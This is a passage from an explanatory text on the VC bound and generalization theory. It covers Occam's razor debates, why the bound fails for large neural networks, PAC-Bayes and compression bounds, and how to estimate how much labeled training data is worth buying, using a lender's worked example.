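Before collecting any data, the lender can use the VC bound to work out that a million loans will be enough to bring ERM's excess error below 0.072, whatever the source turns out to be. A test can't provide this guarantee because it only measures a classifier that already exists. The lender can calculate the test's margin in advance, but not how close training will bring its classifier to the best one in the class. Langford describes a way to combine a bound based on the training error with a test on held-out examples.

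### Does the bound justify preferring simple hypotheses?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Textbooks often mention it alongside the VC bound, which is tighter when d is smaller. Philosophers and computer scientists debate whether the bound justifies the principle.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the first of two papers with this title, argues for a limited justification of Occam's razor that doesn't assume the world is simple. We can guarantee that ERM will find a classifier close to the best in the class only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. If we want this guarantee, we therefore have a reason to express what we know about a problem as a class with as small a dimension as possible.

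The bound guarantees only that the classifier will be close to the best in the chosen class, not that it will be good. If the lender chose a class only to make the bound as small as possible, it would pick one with a single classifier, where d = 0 and there is nothing to learn. It avoids this by using what it knows about the problem. If it suspects that both very low and very high debt are bad signs, it has a reason to choose a richer class than the linear one, even though the guarantee is weaker.

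The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that for every problem where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is. The theory also gives no guidance on how to choose the class. Sterkenburg accepts both points but replies that they rule out only an absolute justification. We always start an inquiry with some beliefs, and it is useful to know how best to proceed from them.

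Others object that the VC dimension doesn't measure simplicity, because it applies to classes, while Occam's razor is usually about individual hypotheses. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noted in 1978 that a small class of complicated hypotheses gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. Vapnik wrote that Occam's razor is misleading if it means using few parameters, since the sine rules have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg answers that a class that can fit fewer patterns is simpler in one reasonable sense, which doesn't depend on how we write the hypotheses down.

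SRM can favor individual classifiers with short descriptions, but which descriptions are short depends on the code the lender chooses. The lender can treat each classifier as a class of its own and give it a weight of 2^(−b), where b is the length of its description in bits. The penalty is then about √(b ln 2/(2n)). With 10,000 loans, a rule that takes 100 bits to describe has a penalty of 0.059, and one that takes 1,000 bits has a penalty of 0.186. For any rule, however odd, some code gives it a short description, and the guarantee holds for every code the lender fixes before seeing the data. Sutherland compares this to contests for the shortest computer program, which ban languages invented after the contest began. Sterkenburg and his co-authors know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual classifier to a small gap, as the VC bound does for classes.

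The philosopher John Norton argues that a preference for simplicity only stands in for facts about the subject at hand. On this view, SRM works well if the good rules happen to be in the classes with low penalties, so justifying simplicity by its success is circular. Sterkenburg (2026) replies that SRM is a good bet even if we don't believe the world is simple.

Suppose a lender has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and can use either SRM on all of them or ERM on the largest. If the smallest class containing the best rule has d = 25, SRM's limit on the excess error is 44% smaller than ERM's. If only the largest class contains the best rule, SRM's limit is about 2% larger. SRM has the smaller limit for 95 of the 100 classes. In the other five cases, the lender will probably notice, because SRM will return either a rule with a high training error or a rule from one of the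 last classes.

This is a good argument about guarantees but a weaker one about accuracy. With 10,000 loans in the debt example, SRM prefers the simpler class, which leaves the lender with a classifier about 12 percentage points less accurate than one from the richer class. Sterkenburg also concedes that no theorem rules out another method that has equally good guarantees without trading fit against simplicity. He proves only that ERM is not such a method when the combined class has infinite VC dimension.

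Two papers on decision-making, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), argue in response to Sterkenburg's first paper that "simplicity" is vague and has no clear relevance to decisions. The VC dimension isn't vague, because it has an exact definition, but the objection about relevance is stronger. The bound counts all mistakes equally, but a lender may lose far more from a default than from turning away a good customer, so the rule with the lowest error may not be the most profitable.

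A related debate is about how the VC dimension compares with Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik report in *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension* that Vapnik named this idea as an important inspiration for VC theory. Popper defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number of observations that can never refute it, whichever observations they are. Similarly, if a class shatters a set of points, no labeling of those points can refute it. But Popper's definition requires this of every set of a given size, while the VC dimension requires it of only one.

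Popper's dimension and the VC dimension can be far apart. The lender's linear rules can fit any labels on two different applicants, but three applicants on a straight line, labelled yes, no, yes in order, refute the whole class. Popper's dimension is therefore 2, however many features there are, while the VC dimension is 11. For the sine rules, the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the labels yes, yes, no, yes refute the class, so Popper's dimension is at most 3, but the VC dimension is infinite. In their later article, *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik leave open whether Popper was a precursor of the theory or described a different kind of learning.

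In *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, Seldin and Schölkopf suggest that the difference lies in who picks the observations. Falsification is active, because a scientist looks for the test most likely to refute a theory and could choose three points on a line. A lender has to learn from whichever applicants turn up. If its features vary continuously, three applicants will practically never lie on a line, and its linear rules can fit any pattern of defaults among almost any 11 applicants.

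## Does the bound say anything useful about large neural networks?

The lender can collect thousands of loans for each of the 11 adjustable numbers in its linear rules. Neural networks that recognise images often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, and many of these networks still do well on new images.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, as a linear classifier does, then applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. The most common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the training data, usually by stochastic gradient descent.

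### The VC dimension of a network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a network with P parameters, D layers and piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU has a VC dimension of at most order PD log P. When P is much larger than D, some network of that size has a VC dimension of at least order PD log(P/D).

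Depth matters because a weight can store many labels in its digits, as the number t does in the sine rules. In the construction behind the lower bound, the network takes two whole numbers, i and j, and outputs yes or no. It has one weight for each value of i, and the binary digits of that weight are the answers for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first layer picks out the weight for i, and each later group of five layers reads the next few digits, so a deeper network can read more digits from each weight. The weights can store any table of answers, so the class shatters the set of all pairs. With 25 million parameters and 48 layers, this construction stores 117 digits in each of about 23 million weights, so d is at least 2.7 billion.

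ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 50 layers and about 25 million parameters. *Is ERM enough?* (2023), a set of UBC lecture slides, puts its VC dimension above a billion. This is an estimate from the general formula, whose lower bound was proved for a specially designed network, not for ResNet-50. The usual training set, ImageNet, has 1.28 million images. For a yes/no task, such as deciding whether an image shows an animal, √(d/n) is then about 28, although a gap between error rates can never exceed 1. Bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1 would take about 100 billion images.

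The bound remains uninformative even if we count the bits in the weights. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are at most 2 to the power of 800 million such networks, so d is at most 800 million and √(d/n) is still 25. The finite-class formula gives a margin of about 15.

### Fitting random labels

The bound could still be useful if training only ever reached a small, simple part of the class with a much lower VC dimension. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They trained several networks on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random category and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives their results without regularisation. Every network reached 100% training accuracy on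 the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about what guessing gives. With regularisation switched on, the network still fitted about 90% of the random labels.

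These results give a lower bound on the VC dimension d of the networks that training can reach. Suppose we merge the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five, so that random categories become random yes/no labels. If the networks could produce only 5% of all labellings of the 50,000 images, a random labelling would be among them 5% of the time. Since Inception fitted a random labelling perfectly, we can be 95% confident that the networks can produce more than 5%. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, d is then at least about 24,800, or about half the number of images. The slides make the stronger remark that AlexNet can shatter CIFAR-10, which nobody can test by trying all 2 to the power of 50,000 labellings, but the weaker result is enough to make the VC bound useless.

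Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + k parameters can fit any labelling of n distinct points with k features. The network computes one weighted total of the features, chosen so that no two points have the same total. Each of its n hidden units subtracts its own threshold from that total. If each threshold lies just below one point's total, only the first unit is active at the point with the lowest total, the first two at the next point, and so on. We can then set the n output weights one at a time, each to give the right answer at the next point. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 parameters.

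The experiment rules out a useful bound for this network that depends only on the class, the sample size and δ. Such a bound must hold for every source of examples, including randomly labelled photographs, on which Inception has a training error of zero and a true error of 90%. The bound must therefore be at least 0.90. It ignores the labels, so it is just as large for the true labels, where the gap between training and true error is only about 0.14. A cleverer proof or a smaller constant cannot bring it below 0.90. The same argument applies to bounds that take account of the training method but not the labels, because the method was the same in both cases.

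### Looking only at what training finds

The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the trained network. Researchers soon proposed several, based on the size of the network's weights and on its margin, the amount by which its output for the right category exceeds its output for any other. Networks trained on true labels tend to have smaller weights and larger margins than networks trained on random labels.

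*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) measures how two of these bounds change as the training set grows. Five-layer networks were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, going from 128 training images to 32,768 cuts the error to about an eleventh and multiplies the bounds by more than 40. The bounds grew more slowly when each training step used more images.

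They then showed that uniform convergence itself can be at fault. In their example, each label is +1 or −1. A few features carry a signal that always matches the label, and a very large number of others are noise. The learner starts with all weights at zero and adds each training example, multiplied by its label, to the weights. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise features, scaled as in their paper. On a new example, the signal moves the score by 4 in the right direction, while the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is therefore wrong on only about four new examples in 100,000.

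On a training example, the noise contributes much more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. It adds about 32 toward the correct label, and the signal adds 4, for a total of about 36. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and the labels alone, the signal still adds 4 but the noise subtracts about 32, so the classifier gets all 1,000 reversed examples wrong.

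The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A guarantee with δ = 5% may exclude 5% of the possible samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every classifier. For at least 90% of samples, the guarantee therefore covers both the sample and its reversed version. The classifier trained on any of these samples has an error of 1 on the reversed sample and a true error of nearly zero, so the uniform gap is nearly 1 and uniform convergence fails. This holds even if H contains only classifiers that training actually produces, all of them with a tiny true error.

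Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same thing in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got every one of them wrong. They conjecture that training generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale and irregular close to the training points.

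In these examples, the error on the reversed sample is higher than the true error, so the gap is in the harmless direction. The argument might not apply to a bound that only limits how far the true error can exceed the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing proof techniques are hard to make one-sided. Their results also do not cover training with explicit regularisation.

### Bounds that depend on the trained network's description

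Skalse argues that VC theory does apply to neural networks. Its theorems are true of them, but they describe the worst case, and randomly labelled images show that a bad case exists. He suggests assuming a prior probability distribution over the functions that a network may have to learn, and asking for success on most of them rather than all.

In a later post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse compares a network of 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 digit images to a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points. The network does well on new data, but we would expect the polynomial to do badly. His explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Training behaves roughly like a random choice among the settings that fit the data, so it usually finds a simple function.

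Bounds with a weight for each classifier make a similar idea precise without assuming that the prior is correct. The last section used one such bound for rules with short descriptions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the general form. Before seeing the data, assign each classifier h a weight w(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

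true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

If all the weights are equal, this is the one-sided finite-class bound. With unequal weights, the bound depends on the weight of the classifier that training finds, not on the size of the class. One can compute the bound for a network by compressing it with a scheme chosen in advance. If the compressed file has C bits, then ln(1/w(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the last term accounts for encoding the file's length.

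This bound is consistent with the random-label experiment because its value can differ between two networks of the same design. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits, so its penalty is above 1, as it should be. A network trained on true labels may compress to much less.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) shows how much compression this takes. Its example is a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet, so the actual gap is 20 points. If the network could be compressed to 30 KiB, the formula would give a penalty of about 26 points. The paper's compressed networks were about ten times that size, which gives a penalty of about 82 points.

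PAC-Bayes bounds extend the formula to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution Q, for example by adding noise to the trained weights. The version that David McAllester introduced in 1999 is

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Here P is a distribution fixed before seeing the data, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q differs from P. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, Q can be spread over them, and the bound includes no penalty for specifying digits of the weights that make no difference.

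Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) combined the two ideas in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained networks while allowing the weights to vary in only a few random directions, and stored the result in very few bits. The table shows the highest true error that their bounds allow.

| Images | Error from guessing | Limit, P fixed without data | Limit, P fitted to part of the data |
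|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The last column looks much better, but Lotfi and colleagues consider it less informative. Most of the learning happens when P is fitted, and the bound then measures the result on the remaining data. A plain Hoeffding bound on those remaining examples did about as well, so the method is close to held-out testing.

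*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) reported upper bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on the error of deep convolutional networks on MNIST, the largest of which had 4.2 million parameters. Older PAC-Bayes bounds, which grow with the number of parameters, exceeded 100% once a network had about 100,000. The new bounds are still about ten times the measured test error of 0.8% to 1.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 10,000 test images, gives a bound of about 2.4%. Like a test, the new bounds need a trained network, so they cannot replace the VC bound for planning how much data to collect.

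Language models have an advantage here because they train on so much data. They learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and the most efficient use of computing power gives them about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) measures loss in nats, where the loss on a prediction is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In a typical case, with three bits per parameter, the paper's bound allows the true loss to exceed the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a true loss of at most about 3.8. This is loose, but still far below the loss of about 11 from random guessing. The largest term in the bound is proportional to the number of bits per training token rather than to its square root, which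 makes the bound tighter because that number is less than 1.

However, the guarantee covers only newly sampled next tokens in contexts the model saw in training, not new documents. Documents are closer to the independent examples that the theory requires, but a language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues say that a useful bound for whole documents would require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

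Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He agrees that the VC dimension does not explain why large networks work. He thinks a learner should use a very flexible class of functions with a mild preference for simple ones, such as high-degree polynomials with a heavier penalty on the higher powers. He shows that such a polynomial can fit pure noise and still describe structured data well, so this behavior is not unique to neural networks.

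### The sceptics' case

A writer who posts as LawrenceC argued the opposite on the forum LessWrong in 2026, starting with *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. LawrenceC was specifically criticising attempts to explain the accuracy of neural networks with generalisation bounds, and argued that the random-label experiment ruled out every explanation based on the class or the training method alone. When a reader asked what result would have supported the VC dimension, LawrenceC answered that the networks should have failed to fit random labels, or should have needed, say, a hundred times as many training steps to fit them as to fit the true labels. In the experiment they needed about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many.

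Another reader replied that the standard 2014 textbook already contained PAC-Bayes bounds and structural risk minimisation, neither of which the experiment addresses. On this view, the experiment showed only that training favours some classifiers over others, and theorists still had to find the right measure of complexity. The follow-up post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, presents Nagarajan and Kolter's result as evidence against this approach. Bounds based on the measures theorists had tried grew with more data, and uniform convergence failed completely in an example where the classifiers were good. LawrenceC thinks a successful explanation would have to depend much more closely on the data and the training method, and notes that nobody has found one since.

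PAC-Bayes bounds may have the same problem. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that these bounds are also nearly useless in their examples, and LawrenceC reports that later one-sided bounds have had little practical success. The useful numbers in the table above are consistent with this because they are for networks that the researchers compressed. In the signal-and-noise example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, good accuracy and a small bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier. A compressed network's bound is a real guarantee for anyone willing to use that network, but it does not explain why the original works.

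Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found further reasons to doubt that tight bounds explain anything. They recomputed the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues for training sets of different sizes. Much of each bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The original networks often have almost no training error, so the bound may mainly measure how much compression harms the network. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew, but Zhang and Louis think a good measure should reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount of data. This second finding is a weaker objection on its own, because the penalty divides the complexity term by n and so still shrinks.

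Other measures are even less stable. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and changed only the training algorithm. A popular measure of the size of the weights fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed.

One PAC-Bayes bound did well in their tests. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, which is close to the quantity in Skalse's explanation. The bound was tight, ranked the image datasets correctly by difficulty and fell with the error as the amount of data grew. But the calculation replaces the network with an idealised, infinitely wide one. The bound also cannot account for differences between training algorithms or for how real networks learn new features, and it applies to the error of a randomly drawn classifier rather than that of the network in use.

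The disagreement is partly about what a theory should provide. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that describes the training process, final weights and performance of networks, with no special role for generalisation bounds. LawrenceC reviewed their paper sceptically, then wrote *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* after reading more of the work on very wide networks, which led to a practical method for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. In that post, LawrenceC still calls the results of 2016 and 2019 "genuinely damning" for the older PAC-Bayes and uniform-convergence approaches.

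## How can the bound be used to estimate the cost of training data?

The VC bound contains only d, n and δ, so a lender can solve it for n before buying any records. Some other bounds can be computed only after a network has been trained.

### The sample-size formula

The bound without a logarithm limits the uniform gap to K√((d + ln(1/δ))/n) for some constant K. Let ε be the gap that the lender will tolerate. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for n gives

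n ≈ C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

where C = K². If each labelled example costs c dollars, the data cost c × n. The value of C comes from the proof, and different proofs give very different values.

Whatever the value of C, halving ε quadruples the cost, and doubling d roughly doubles it if d is much larger than ln(1/δ). For the lender, d is 11 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0 at 95% confidence, so doubling d raises the cost by 79%. Raising the confidence level adds little to the cost because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

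Domke's *Learning Theory* uses Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier to show that narrowing the gap between observed and true error takes many more examples than raising confidence. A gap of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 examples. Each tenfold reduction in the failure probability adds about 461 examples, while a tenfold reduction in the gap, at 95% confidence, raises the total to about 73,800.

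The textbook bound contains a logarithm of n, which changes these ratios slightly. For d = 11 and 95% confidence, halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the required n by 4.5 instead of 4, and doubling d multiplies it by 2.1 instead of 2.

### Three answers for the lender

Suppose the lender can buy records of finished loans for 10 cents each. It wants a uniform gap of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence for linear rules on 10 features. With these values, the textbook bound requires

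n ≥ 3,200 × ln(80((2n)¹¹ + 1))

Since n is on both sides, the lender has to solve for it by repeated substitution. Putting 1,000 into the right-hand side gives about 281,600, putting that back in gives 480,100, and the next two rounds give 498,900 and 500,300. The answer settles at about 500,000 loans, which cost $50,000.

If we ignore the confidence term and set C = 1, the bound gives an estimate of d/ε² = 4,400 loans, which would cost $440. A popular rule of thumb, ten examples for each unit of VC dimension, gives 110 loans, or $11.

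The table also gives ERM's average gap on the earlier coin-toss source, where a fair coin decides every outcome. This gap is about 0.4√(d/n).

| Method | Loans | Cost at 10 cents | ERM's average gap on coin-toss outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, 10d | 110 | $11 | 0.12 |
| d/ε² | 4,400 | $440 | 0.02 |
| Textbook bound | 500,000 | $50,000 | 0.002 |

The $50,000 pays for a guarantee that holds for every source of loans and every way of choosing a linear rule. On the coin-toss source the lender needs to spend far less, because about 700 loans bring the average gap down to 0.05.

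The $440 figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. No theorem guarantees a gap of 0.05 with 4,400 loans, but 4,400 is about right if the true constant is near 1.

The $11 figure doesn't take the target of 0.05 into account, since 10d is the same whatever gap the lender wants. On the coin-toss source, 110 loans leave a gap more than twice the target. Even measuring the error of one rule chosen in advance to within 0.05 requires 738 loans by Hoeffding's inequality.

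The guaranteed figure also depends on the proof. The version with a ghost sample of n² gives about 48,300 loans, or $4,800, and chaining with the constant 70 gives about 22 million, or $2.2 million. All of these figures are valid, so the lender can use the lowest.

The formula is more reliable for comparing two budgets than for estimating a total, because C cancels in the comparison. Domke says the bound on the gap is often hundreds of times larger than the actual gap. In a total, any error in the bound is squared, so a bound that is 100 times too large overstates n by a factor of 10,000.

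Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Learning From Data*, recommends using the VC bound as a guide "relatively if not absolutely". In his experience, the bound tends to be equally loose for different classes of classifiers, so it can still help to compare them, though he says this is an observation and not a theorem. When L* is close to zero, the excess error falls almost as fast as d/n, so halving it takes only about twice as much data, rather than the four times that √(d/n) implies.

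For large neural networks, the bound gives unrealistically high cost estimates. At 10 cents a label, labeling the 100 billion images needed to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1 for ResNet-50 would cost $10 billion, while labeling its usual training set would cost $128,000.

### Where the rule of thumb comes from

Abu-Mostafa uses the textbook bound to estimate how many examples are needed for a gap of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence. He gets about 30,000 for d = 3, 40,000 for d = 4 and 50,000 for d = 5, or roughly 10,000 per unit of VC dimension. He calls this a gross overestimate and says that about 10 per unit is more practical. Chan does the same calculation for d = 3 and gives the same rule, which reduces the estimate from 30,000 examples to 30.

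In his lecture slides, Abu-Mostafa illustrates the rule with a graph of n^d × e^(−n), which has the same general shape as the textbook bound. But the bound has e^(−nε²/8) in place of e^(−n). For a gap of 0.05, ε²/8 is 1/3,200, so one unit on the graph stands for 3,200 examples, and 110 units stand for 352,000. The graph explains why n should grow in proportion to d, but it doesn't explain the factor of ten.

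That factor is at least as old as Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, who studied networks of linear classifiers. Take a network with W weights and N units, and let ε here be the tolerated true error instead of the gap. They proved that if the network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training examples right, and there are at least

(32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

of them, then its true error is almost certainly at most ε. Without the constant and the logarithm, this is W/ε. For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1, and the number of examples is ten times the number of weights. Baum and Haussler note that Widrow had suggested this rule in 1987 and that it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

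The ten in the rule of thumb is 1/0.1, the reciprocal of a 10% error rate. For 95% accuracy the multiple would be 20, and the lender would need 220 loans instead of 110. The formula contains 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because it covers only networks that make few training errors, and an error rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near one half. For 90% accuracy, the theorem requires a rule that is wrong on only 5% of the training sample. If the lender's best linear rule is wrong on 18% of applicants, the lender will almost never find such a rule for a large sample, so the rule of thumb doesn't apply.

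Even for networks that meet the condition, the theorem requires far more examples than the rule. For 1,000 weights, 50 units and 90% accuracy, the theorem requires about 3.1 million examples and the rule 10,000. Baum and Haussler thought that the theorem's constant of 32 was certainly too high and that the logarithm might be unnecessary. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, every learning method needs on the order of W/ε examples on some sources, so only the constant and the logarithm are in doubt.

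### What does a label cost?

The lender's labels are facts about past loans, but many classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. The price of a hand-made label depends mainly on how long it takes to make and who can provide it.

Until recently, a common source of simple labels was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where a task often paid only a few cents. In a pricing example on the *Amazon Augmented AI* page of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, three workers check each of 200,000 scanned pages, and each worker is paid 1.2 cents per page. AWS's fee of 2 to 3 cents a page brings the total to $12,200, or 6.1 cents a page. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* page lists payments from 1.2 cents to $1.20 per task.

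These prices are out of date. Abdullahi reported in August 2026 that Amazon Mechanical Turk would close on September 30 (*Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*). The closure also removed these workers from Augmented AI, according to AlternativeTo (*Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026*, 2026).

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and AI tasks, sets prices by time. It requires pay of at least $8 an hour, recommends $12, and usually charges companies a 42.8% fee on top. With the fee, an hour at the recommended rate costs $17.14. A label that takes 30 seconds therefore costs about 14 cents, and labels from three people cost 43 cents. The 10 cents in the lender's example would buy about 21 seconds of one person's time.

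Expert labels cost far more. In their 2025 blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that each high-quality example for improving a language model after its initial training costs about $100. The table applies these prices to the three sample sizes for d = 11 and a gap of 0.05.

| Method | Examples | 10 cents | 43 cents | $100 |
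|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, 10d | 110 | $11 | $47 | $11,000 |
| d/ε² | 4,400 | $440 | $1,900 | $440,000 |
| Textbook bound | 500,000 | $50,000 | $215,000 | $50 million |

If each example costs 10 cents, a company can buy more data than it needs. At $100 each, 110 examples cost $11,000 and 4,400 cost $440,000, and the formula is little help in choosing between them.

For training data, it is often cheaper to buy more examples with one label each than to follow AWS's recommendation of several reviewers per item. Suppose each reviewer makes random mistakes on 10% of items. The difference in error between any two classifiers, measured with these labels, is then 80% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.1), so the company needs 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many examples to compensate. A majority vote of three reviewers is wrong on 2.8% of items, so the company needs only 1.12 times as many examples,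 but it pays for three labels on each. For every example it would need with error-free labels, it pays for 3.37 labels with three reviewers and 1.56 with one.

This argument fails if the reviewers all make the same mistakes, because then neither more reviewers nor more examples will remove them. It also doesn't apply to test data. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of cases would appear to be wrong on 14% if a random 10% of the test labels were wrong.

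### How much data is worth buying?

If the lender can put a price on mistakes, it can work out how much accuracy is worth paying for instead of picking a gap in advance. Let V be the amount it would lose if its rule were wrong about every applicant. If it will use the rule on 10,000 applicants and loses $100 on each mistake, V is $1,000,000, so each percentage point of error costs $10,000. This treats all mistakes as equally costly.

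The lender pays for data and for the remaining excess error. L* doesn't matter here because no amount of data changes it. If the excess error is K√(d/n), the total is

V × K√(d/n) + c × n

The first term falls with n and the second rises. The total is lowest where the derivative is zero, which means that the last example bought saves exactly what it costs:

½VK√d × n^(−3/2) = c

and therefore

n* = (VK√d / (2c))^(2/3)

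With V = $1,000,000, K = 1, d = 11 and c = $0.10, n* is about 65,000 loans, which cost $6,500. The remaining excess error is 1.3 percentage points, which costs $13,000.

The total cost of data and excess error is lowest when the excess error costs twice as much as the data. Buying 1% more data raises spending on data by 1% but lowers the excess error by only about 0.5%, so at that point the added spending equals the savings. If the √(d/n) rate is right, a lender has bought too much data when it has spent more than half of what its excess error costs.

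| Price per label | Best number to buy (n*) | Spending on data | Remaining excess error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 65,000 | $6,500 | 1.3 points | $19,500 |
| $0.43 | 24,600 | $10,600 | 2.1 points | $31,700 |
| $100 | 650 | $65,000 | 13 points | $195,000 |

When the price per label rises by a factor of 1,000, the best number of examples falls by a factor of 100 and spending rises by a factor of 10. At $100 a label, the lender may do better to buy no labels. In the debt example, the rule "nobody defaults" is wrong on 35% of applicants and the best linear rule on 20%. The extra 15 points of error cost the lender $150,000, which is less than the $195,000 total.

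The best number of examples to buy, n*, is much less sensitive to K than the sample size needed to reach a fixed ε. The earlier calculation with nearly fair coins gives a K of about 0.17, and the textbook bound gives about 10. Over that range, n* rises from about 20,000 to 300,000 and spending from $2,000 to $30,000, a factor of 15. The sample size for a fixed ε rises by a factor of almost 3,500.

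A wrong guess for K still raises the lender's total cost. If K is 0.17 and the lender buys data as if K were 1, the total is about $8,700, instead of $6,000 with the right K. If it relies on the textbook bound and buys 300,000 loans, the total is about $31,000. A small pilot purchase can give a better estimate of K.

Doubling the VC dimension d doubles the data required for a fixed gap, but it raises n* by only 26%, because the lender accepts a somewhat larger error instead of paying for twice as many loans.

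Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, use a more general learning curve, in which accuracy is Z − αn^(−β). Z is the highest accuracy that any amount of data can give, and β sets how fast accuracy approaches it. The √(d/n) rate is the case β = ½, with Z = 1 − L*. For other values of β, the same derivation gives

n* = (αβV/c)^(1/(1+β))

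and the remaining excess error costs 1/β times as much as the data. If the labels have no noise and the error falls as d/n, then β = 1. In that case the lender should buy about 10,500 loans for $1,050, and the remaining error costs another $1,050.

In one of Chaintreau and colleagues' examples, a word of text costs $0.001 to produce in a widely used language and $0.003 in a rare one. If accuracy is worth the same in both languages and β = ½, a buyer that minimises its total cost gets 48% as much data for the rare language, and its excess error there is 44% higher. The researchers also found that requiring marketplaces to balance groups can drive sellers out of a small market, but that in a large one the cost of the requirement can become a negligible share of the total value.

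### Sellers with different costs

A single price is unrealistic when the data belong to people who value them differently. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) replaces the number of examples with a budget B. In one example, a drug company wants to train a disease classifier on patients' medical records. Each patient has a private minimum price, and those who have the disease may want more money. If the company offers everyone the same low price, it may get mostly the records of healthy people.

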